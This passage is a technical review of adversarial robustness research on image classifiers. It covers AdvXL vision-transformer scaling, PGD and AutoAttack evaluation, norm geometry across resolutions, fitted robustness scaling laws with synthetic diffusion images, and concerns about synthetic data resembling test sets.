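ViT-g's gain per doubling of compute depends on the model it is compared with. Against Swin-L, it gained 3.2 points per doubling. Against the ConvNeXt-L of Singh and colleagues, tested at 320 pixels, it gained 11.6 points with 35 times the compute, or about 2.3 points per doubling. The ConvNeXt-L started from clean pretrained weights, and the table does not count the compute used to produce them.

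The last increase in model size, from ViT-H to ViT-g, used 60% more compute and raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, with no change in clean accuracy. Both models were tested on the same 5,000 images, so the gain is probably larger than sampling error, although a second training run might have produced a different result.

Wang and colleagues' table lists ViT-H with 304 million weights, which must be a misprint. ViT-H usually has about 632 million weights, and a ViT-L image encoder has roughly 304 million. The published compute confirms the larger figure. The counting rule that reproduces the compute of the other runs gives about 39.6 units for 632 million weights and only about half that for 304 million.

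### Attacks the models had not trained against

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits restrict only the total change, so an attacker can change a few colour values by a large amount. With an ℓ1 radius of 75, an attacker can move 75 colour values from one end of their range to the other, or change about 4,800 values (only 1.4% of the 338,688 in a 336-pixel image) by 4/255 each. ℓ∞ training does not expose a model to such concentrated changes, which helps explain why the ℓ1 scores are so much lower than the others.

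ViT-g scored 70.4% under the ℓ2 attack and 46.7% under the ℓ1 attack, 14.2 and 12.9 points above the previous best results on the list. However, image size strongly affects these scores. Testing the same ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its accuracy by 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1, but only 1.7 under ℓ∞.

The reason is largely geometric. Suppose an attacker has a perturbation δ for a small image and stretches it by a factor s in width and height. The stretched perturbation δ′ then covers s² times as many pixels, and approximately

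$$\|\delta'\|_\infty=\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta'\|_2=s\,\|\delta\|_2,\qquad \|\delta'\|_1=s^2\,\|\delta\|_1$$

Going from 224 to 336 pixels increases the image's side length by a factor of 1.5. An ℓ2 radius of 2 on the larger image then allows about the same visible change as a radius of 1.3 on the smaller one, and an ℓ1 radius of 75 on the larger image is equivalent to about 33 on the smaller one. Testing at a higher resolution therefore weakens ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks unless the radius also increases.

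The final AdvXL models were presumably tested at 336 pixels, the image size used in their last training stage, so their margins over the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels are reasonably fair. Comparing them with models at 224 pixels would greatly exaggerate the advantage. The 14.2-point margin also leaves out Swin-L, the best earlier model under ℓ∞, because its weights were not public, so Wang and colleagues could not test it under the other norms.

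### ConvNeXt against ViT

Wang and colleagues chose ViTs for the largest runs after comparing them with ConvNeXts at two scales, using the same two-stage recipe.

| Training data | ViT, clean / PGD-20 | ConvNeXt, clean / PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, Base size | 73.0% / 52.5% | 73.9% / 54.2% |
| LAION-400M, Large size | 80.5% / 62.2% | 77.9% / 58.5% |

ConvNeXt led by 1.7 points of robust accuracy at the smaller scale and trailed by 3.7 at the larger. This fits the usual expectation that a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images help most when data is limited. But model size, dataset and loss all changed between the two rows, so the comparison does not show which change reversed the order.

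ViT-L is also larger than ConvNeXt-L, with 307 million weights to 198 million. One forward pass at 224 pixels takes 61.4 GFLOPs for ViT-L and about 34.5 for ConvNeXt-L, an estimate based on the published compute of an earlier ConvNeXt-L run. ViT-L therefore used about 1.8 times as much compute on the same number of samples. At the average rate of 2.5 points per doubling, that could account for about two points of its 3.7-point lead. The Base models are nearly the same in size and compute, so ConvNeXt's lead on ImageNet-1k is a fairer result. Training a ConvNeXt with as many weights as ViT-L on LAION-400M, using the same compute, would show whether ViTs scale better.

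### PGD-20, AutoAttack and the choice of test images

The scaling table uses PGD-20, which is weaker than AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) gives an idea of the difference, though none of the 11 leading robust ImageNet models it tested came from AdvXL. For the ten that consist of a single network, accuracy was 2.0 to 3.6 points higher under 100-step PGD with cross-entropy than under AutoAttack. For the eleventh, which mixes a robust network with an ordinary one, the gap was 9.2 points.

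PGD overestimated robust accuracy less for larger models of the same design. Among ConvNeXts with a convolutional stem, the overestimate fell from 3.6 points for the T size to 3.0 for S, 2.3 for B and 2.0 for L. The L model therefore led the T model by 6.7 points under PGD but by 8.3 under AutoAttack. If AdvXL's ViTs follow the same pattern, the PGD-20 table slightly understates the benefit of size. Checking this would require AutoAttack results for all eight runs, but Wang and colleagues have released weights only for the final ViT-H and ViT-g.

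The choice of test images can matter as much as the attack. Under AutoAttack, the 2024 evaluation reports 57.3% for Swin-L, while Wang and colleagues list 59.6% and *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports 59.9%. The lower figure seems to come from a larger test set, since the 2024 evaluation includes scores such as 58.31%, which are impossible with exactly 5,000 images. For the five models tested in both that evaluation and the MALT paper, the evaluation's AutoAttack results are 2.1 to 2.7 points lower.

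RobustBench's 5,000 images may thus be easier than the full validation set. But fewer than one in a thousand random samples would be this far off, so other differences, such as how the programs resized the images, probably contributed. If the AdvXL models lost as much in the same test, ViT-g would score between 68% and 69%, and its lead over Swin-L would stay about the same.

In the AdvXL results, ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD-20 after its second training stage but 69.8% under AutoAttack after its third, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. Easier test images and the higher final resolution could together explain the rise.

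### Stronger and adaptive attacks

An attack stronger than AutoAttack might lower the AdvXL scores. Experience with similar models suggests that they would not fall far. Melamed and colleagues note that AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Their method, MALT, also considers how quickly a change to the image can close the gap to each class. For class j and predicted class ℓ, it computes

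$$\frac{N_j(x)-N_\ell(x)}{\|\nabla N_j(x)-\nabla N_\ell(x)\|}$$

where N gives the network's scores. It does this for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and attacks the nine with values closest to zero. In one case, it broke an image by aiming at a class ranked 52nd by score. Yet over five robust ImageNet models, including Swin-L, MALT lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 points compared with AutoAttack, which is one to three images out of 5,000.

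The 2024 evaluation had a similar result with a different attack, which increases the gap between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the right one. Alone, this attack reduced Swin-L's accuracy to 57.35%, compared with 57.26% for the full AutoAttack set.

Models with an added defensive component can lose more accuracy under adaptive attack. MeanSparse adds an operator to an already robust network to suppress small variations in its features. According to RobustBench, this raised a network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 44.78%. An adaptive attack that replaced the operator's gradient with a usable approximation lowered the accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's. AdvXL's models are standard ViTs without such an operator, so there is less reason to suspect misleading gradients, but no adaptive attack on them as classifiers seems to have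 been published.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 30 robust ImageNet models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, whose newest entries dated from 2024. The highest AutoAttack score was 62.12%, for a Swin-L with MeanSparse, so neither AdvXL model was on the list. AdvXL's lead of 8.9 points over that Swin-L may be an underestimate if MeanSparse's gain is as fragile on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100.

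In Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, the best ordinary model reached 91.0% clean accuracy and the median ordinary model reached 82.6%. All 30 robust models scored below that median and at least 9.5 points below the best. AdvXL's 83.9% is above the median and 7.1 points below the best. These gaps do not measure how much clean accuracy AdvXL lost through adversarial training, since an ordinary ViT-g trained on the same web images would probably score well above 83.9%.

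### Larger radii and repeated training

Wang and colleagues give results at only one radius for each norm, but Liu and colleagues plot AutoAttack accuracy against radius for adversarially trained ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs, XCiTs and Swins. A similar curve for the AdvXL models would show how quickly they lose robustness beyond 4/255.

The closest substitute is another group's tests of the released weights. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with each AdvXL encoder and attacked the whole system at three radii. The table gives the resulting CIDEr scores on COCO captions.

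| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 108.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 |

At 8/255, twice the training radius, the AdvXL encoders kept about 40% of their clean score, while FARE kept 15%. ViT-g scored one to three points higher than ViT-H at every radius, consistent with its small lead on ImageNet. Captioning scores cannot be converted into classification accuracy, but these results show that the released encoders' robustness carries over to a task and an attack that Wang and colleagues did not use.

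Wang and colleagues say that training models at this scale takes thousands of TPU or GPU days, so testing the finished weights is much easier than repeating the training. Each row of the scaling table appears to come from a single run. The only hint of variation between runs is that the three ImageNet-1k results changed by 0.1 to 0.5 points between versions of the paper, possibly because the second stage also changed. If runs vary by half a point, the 2.2-point gains from size and training length are secure, but the 1.4-point gain from ImageNet-21k is less precise than it looks.

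No other group seems to have published a replication of the web-scale training. ΔCLIP comes closest, but it shares some authors and uses a different recipe. A group with less compute could start with the ViT-L runs on ImageNet-21k, which took 1.7 and 3.4 units of compute. Three runs of each, plus three on ImageNet-1k, would take about 20 units, less than a third of what the single ViT-g run took.

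## Fitted scaling laws and synthetic images as an alternative to web data

A fitted scaling law is a formula that predicts accuracy for combinations of model size and data that nobody has trained, including ones too large to train. It can also give the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and estimate the maximum achievable accuracy. Fitting one takes many runs in which model size and data vary independently. The eight AdvXL runs are not enough to fit one, because even a simple law has five constants and the runs often change several things at once.

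Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using 238 training runs. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they trained on synthetic images from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, had earlier explored whether images from a generator trained only on the original training set could replace extra photographs from outside it.

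### Model size, number of images and image quality

The networks were eight WideResNets (wide convolutional networks) with 6 to 316 million weights. They trained on 5 to 100 million images against ten-step attacks at 8/255, using the TRADES loss. Nearly every image appeared only once, so the number of distinct images nearly equaled the number of samples seen.

To measure image quality, Bartoldson and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A fixed, ordinary network turns each image into a list of features. If the real images' features have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the generated images' features have mean μ′ and covariance Σ′, then

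$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu'\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and it is zero if the means and covariances match. The seven sets of generated images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The worst sets came from stopping one generator after a few denoising steps. Its images had an FID of 35.54 with 5 steps and 1.82 with 20.

Small differences in FID can affect robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced one generator's images with those of a newer one, which lowered the FID from 3.17 to 1.97. The switch raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to a new record, even though the two sets of images looked the same.

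### The fitted formula

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of training images. With its constants filled in, the main law of Bartoldson and colleagues is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. The third is a floor that remains however large N and D become. Worse images raise the floor. They also shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

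A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

AutoAttack usually gives a figure about one point lower. The table applies both formulas to three networks, assuming an FID of 1.65 throughout. The middle network's sample count is an estimate from its compute budget.

| Network | Weights | Samples | First term | Second term | Predicted accuracy, PGD-40 | Measured accuracy, AutoAttack |
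|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (earlier record) | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 73.6% | 73.7% |

The law ranks the networks correctly. After allowing for the stronger attack, its predictions are each about a point too low, perhaps because these three runs mixed some real CIFAR-10 photographs with the generated images. The law also predicted the loss well for two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they made a more complicated version for those.

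### How to divide compute between model and data

Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. The multiplier is large because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image, and because the attack adds computation. By the researchers' count, a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much arithmetic as an ordinary step. This is slightly less than the eleven times given by the K + 1 count, because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights.

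With compute fixed, the loss is lowest when 0.24 times the first term equals 0.23 times the second, so the two terms should be nearly equal. The best sizes then grow with compute C as

$$N \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.52}$$

With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.0 times as large and is trained on 3.3 times as many images. The earlier record-holder's second term was nearly twice its first, which means the network was too large for its number of training images. The WideResNet-82-8 was less than a third of the size, used the same compute, and scored 0.9 points higher. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and it takes less compute to run afterwards.

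The split between model and data depends on the fitting method and the image quality. A simpler method, which follows the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, gave exponents of 0.56 for the model and 0.43 for the data. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, since adding poor images helps less.

The largest network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the earlier record, and 93.68% on clean images. RobustBench lists it first for CIFAR-10. It was trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct images. Another network from the same study was trained without real photographs and reached 71.7%.

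Further gains along this curve require large increases in compute. If model and data grow together, each doubling of compute removes about 8% of the loss above the floor. For the record network, the next doubling would add about 0.8 points of accuracy, and later doublings would add less. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect synthetic images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

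A different architecture can do better than the scaling curve fitted to WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViTs with 2-pixel patches on a mix of real images and 50 million generated ones.

| Network | Samples | Robust accuracy at 8/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 100 million | 71.31% |
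| ViT-L/2 | 100 million | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 300 million | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 500 million | 74.97% |

The last network was trained on as many samples as the WideResNet-94-16, but these came from a sixth as many distinct generated images, each used eight or nine times. It still scored 1.3 points higher, so repeating good synthetic images a few times does not prevent a strong result. In shorter training runs, the ViT-B's accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.9% with real photographs alone, 73.6% with generated images alone, and 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one.

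### The predicted ceiling

With perfect synthetic images (FID = 0) and unlimited N and D, only the constant 0.48 remains in the law. The linear fit converts this to 89.8%. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, the floor is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%.

The first figure is a long extrapolation, since the best network in the study reached 74%. The study's more complicated law has a loss floor of 0.52 at an FID of zero, which the same conversion turns into 87% accuracy. The conversion is also a weak point. Its line fits the trained networks well, but it reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and exceeds 100% at lower losses, so the true relationship can't stay linear. The study is good evidence that progress slows, but weaker evidence that it stops near 90%.

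### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether some of the remaining errors were due to something other than the network. The WideResNet-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three team members then classified the clean versions.

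The researchers called an attacked image valid if two of the four judges identified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images failed this test. Some had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of them, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the animal or object look like another class.

On average, the people correctly classified 64% of the images that fooled the network. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the scaling law's ceiling. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

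The two 90% figures may agree partly by luck. The people did about 25% better on the clean versions of the 2,629 images but still got at least a tenth of them wrong, so around three points of their 9.5-point error rate have nothing to do with the attack. Only three people took part, all from the team. The attack also targeted one particular network, and a different network would have produced different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more than attacks on ordinary ones, so the number of invalid images may rise as networks improve.

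Human judgement isn't a strict limit for a classifier either. An attacker can turn two images x and x′ with different labels into the same picture only if

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty \le 2\epsilon$$

and only then is it impossible to classify both correctly under attack. Two photographs of different things are rarely that close in every colour value. A network could in principle pass 90% by picking up traces of the original image that people miss. It would then be giving the benchmark's answer for pictures that look like something else, which is a doubtful kind of success. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the test and designing attacks that keep the original class visible.

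The same thing can happen in training. In one of their examples, the ordinary ten-step training attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label stayed "horse".

### What carries over to ImageNet

The 90% ceiling for CIFAR-10 does not carry over to ImageNet. At 4/255 an attacker can change each colour value only half as much as at 8/255, which should make fewer images invalid. But a 224-pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Turning one breed into another takes a smaller change than turning a horse into a dog. Both of these differences should make more images invalid. Other researchers have found small perturbations that fool people on ImageNet under an ℓ2 limit, but it is an open question how many images in the usual ℓ∞ test become invalid.

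The fitted constants are unlikely to carry over to AdvXL either. They describe WideResNets trained on labelled synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, whereas AdvXL's web photographs are real, have captions and cover many other subjects. FID could measure how far these photographs are from ImageNet, but useful variety would worsen the score just as poor quality does.

The amount of data is also hard to match. The CIFAR-10 record used 300 million distinct images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set. The same multiple for ImageNet-1k would be 7.7 billion images, each much larger than a CIFAR-10 image.

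The advice to grow model and data together is more likely to hold. It agrees with the AdvXL runs, where ViT-H clearly beat ViT-L on ImageNet-21k but barely did so on ImageNet-1k. Bartoldson and colleagues name ViTs on ImageNet as a case that still needs testing.

A small version of that test looks feasible. A group could train ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L on 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 million web images at 112 pixels with one-step attacks, and then give each network AdvXL's usual second stage. These 15 runs would take about 15 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs by the counting rule that reproduces AdvXL's compute, which is less than a quarter of what the ViT-g run took. They would be enough for a first estimate of the five constants, but not for a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

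### Synthetic images in ImageNet training

Experiments with ordinary training give some reason for caution about synthetic images at this scale. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) found that the loss of ImageNet classifiers fell as a power law as the training set grew from 125,000 to 4 million synthetic images, but more slowly than with real images. Better prompts made the images more varied and narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) describes earlier work in which a ResNet-50 trained on real and synthetic images did worse than one trained on real images alone once the synthetic images outnumbered the real ones by more than four to one. The paper attributes this to a generator tuned too closely to ImageNet, and its own more varied images did not cause the decline.

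Synthetic images improve robustness when they serve as extra examples in adversarial training, but not by themselves. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic images without adversarial training were considerably more vulnerable to attack than models trained on real photographs. This was particularly true of models that learned from labels.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, measured that benefit on ImageNet. They started from DINOv3 weights, which were pretrained at large scale without labels, and trained with and without 4 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, about three times the size of ImageNet-1k. In a further run, they added a loss term that pulled the classifier's features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for the same picture. Each cell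 gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

| Network | Real images only | With synthetic images | With synthetic images and the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.9 / 49.4 | 74.4 / 54.3 | 76.3 / 56.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.8 / 51.6 | 74.7 / 54.9 | 76.9 / 55.5 |

Synthetic images added 4.9 points of robust accuracy for the ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for the ViT-B. The reported spread for each figure was below half a point, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the CIFAR-10 runs with synthetic images lasted at least twice as long as those without, and if the ImageNet runs followed the same pattern, some of the gain comes from the extra training.

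Another comparison suggests that longer training could replace some of the benefit of synthetic images. The ViT-B of Singh and colleagues, which had a convolutional stem, reached 54.7% after 250 epochs on ImageNet-1k alone, about the same as the 54.9% here with synthetic images. The benefit also did not extend to every attack. Under an ℓ2 attack, adding synthetic images to training lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B here from 53.3% to 50.8%.

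Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data works. They found that on CIFAR-10, synthetic images led networks to concentrate the information needed for classification in fewer dimensions, and suggest this could be because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. But in the fitted law, quality has a clear effect. The two could both be right if easy, typical examples help adversarial training and a low FID only ensures that these examples resemble the test images.

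### The 71.54% result on ImageNet

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu and colleagues report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1k, 0.54 points above the 71.0% Wang and colleagues reached with AdvXL's ViT-g. Earlier attempts to use synthetic data on ImageNet had brought only limited improvements.

Wu and colleagues varied the amount of synthetic data, the size of the model and the training strategy, and report that the first two play a crucial role. Swings in the training loss, which they call loss oscillation, led to adversarial overfitting, so they developed strategies to reduce the oscillation. The need for these strategies suggests that more synthetic images alone may not be enough.

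The lead over ViT-g, the best web-scale model, is too small to rank the two methods, and the result is better read as a tie. The 0.54-point difference amounts to 27 of 5,000 test images. If both networks were tested on the same images, the lead would exceed sampling error only if fewer than about 4% of the images were classified correctly by only one network, which is unlikely for two networks trained so differently.

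Even a tie would be important if synthetic images had fully replaced web data, but whether they did depends on where the generator and the starting weights came from. A generator trained only on ImageNet adds no outside photographs. One trained on captioned web images passes on some information from them, as do classifier weights like DINOv3's. A fair comparison of compute would include training the generator, producing the images, and the clean training run that produced AdvXL's text encoder.

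### Whether synthetic images resemble the test images too closely

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, object that large synthetic datasets may inflate benchmark scores. A generator that produces tens of millions of images will produce some that closely resemble test images, and a network trained on those has in effect trained on part of the test set.

Simple probability shows how this can happen without any copying. Suppose a generated image has a chance p of landing very close to a given test image. Among M generated images, the chance that at least one does so is

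$$1-(1-p)^M \approx 1-e^{-pM}$$

With p = 1 in 10 million, this is 0.5% for 50,000 images and 99% for 50 million.

Pan and colleagues give three pieces of evidence. Synthetic datasets were much closer to the test set, measured by a network's features, than the original training images were. The test images that gained most from synthetic training had the closest synthetic neighbours. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

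The last experiment shows that the nearby images provide most of the benefit, but choosing them requires access to the test set, which ordinary training on synthetic images does not use. If the generator was trained only on the original training images, as in Gowal and colleagues' work, it has no information about the specific test images. The formula above then applies equally to any new photograph of the same kind, and a network that does well because its training images densely cover the range of such photographs has generalised in the usual sense. On this view, the benchmark score is a fair measure of performance on new images like those in CIFAR-10, though it may be of little use for predicting performance on images from elsewhere.

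The objection is stronger when the generator was trained on web images, because those may include the test photographs, a risk that web-trained classifiers also face. A new test set collected in the same way as the old one would help settle the matter. If networks trained on synthetic images lose more accuracy on it than networks trained on real images, their old scores were inflated.

### Scaling laws for average-case robustness

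Larger datasets and models also help ordinary networks withstand changes that no attacker has optimised. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes:

- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture
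- added objects from other photographs
- common corruptions such as blur
- drawings and other renditions of the same classes

They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a change makes a model get wrong. Fitted separately, it fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 for every tenfold increase in model size. But the larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they obtained

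$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

Model size accounted for almost all of the apparent benefit of data. The kind of data may matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not match it. The 36 models differ in architecture and training method as well as in size and data, so the coefficients describe this collection of models and may not predict the effect of training one model on more data.

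These laws are about a different question from the one that AutoAttack asks. The tests apply the same fixed or random changes to every model, without using its gradients to search for the change that would hurt it most. For a model whose score depends linearly on d colour values with weights w, a random change of ±ε to each value typically moves the score by ε‖w‖₂, while the worst change moves it by ε‖w‖₁. If the weights are of similar size, the ratio between the two is

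$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2} \approx \sqrt{d}$$

which is about 388 for a 224-pixel colour image. A model can therefore be very steady under random changes and still fail under an aimed one that nobody can see.

Ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, had 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet under Schlarmann and colleagues' attack at 2/255, despite its size and web-scale data. Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing gradient-based attacks next. Against models without adversarial training, such attacks at 4/255 would probably succeed nearly 100% of the time at every scale, which would leave no trend to fit.
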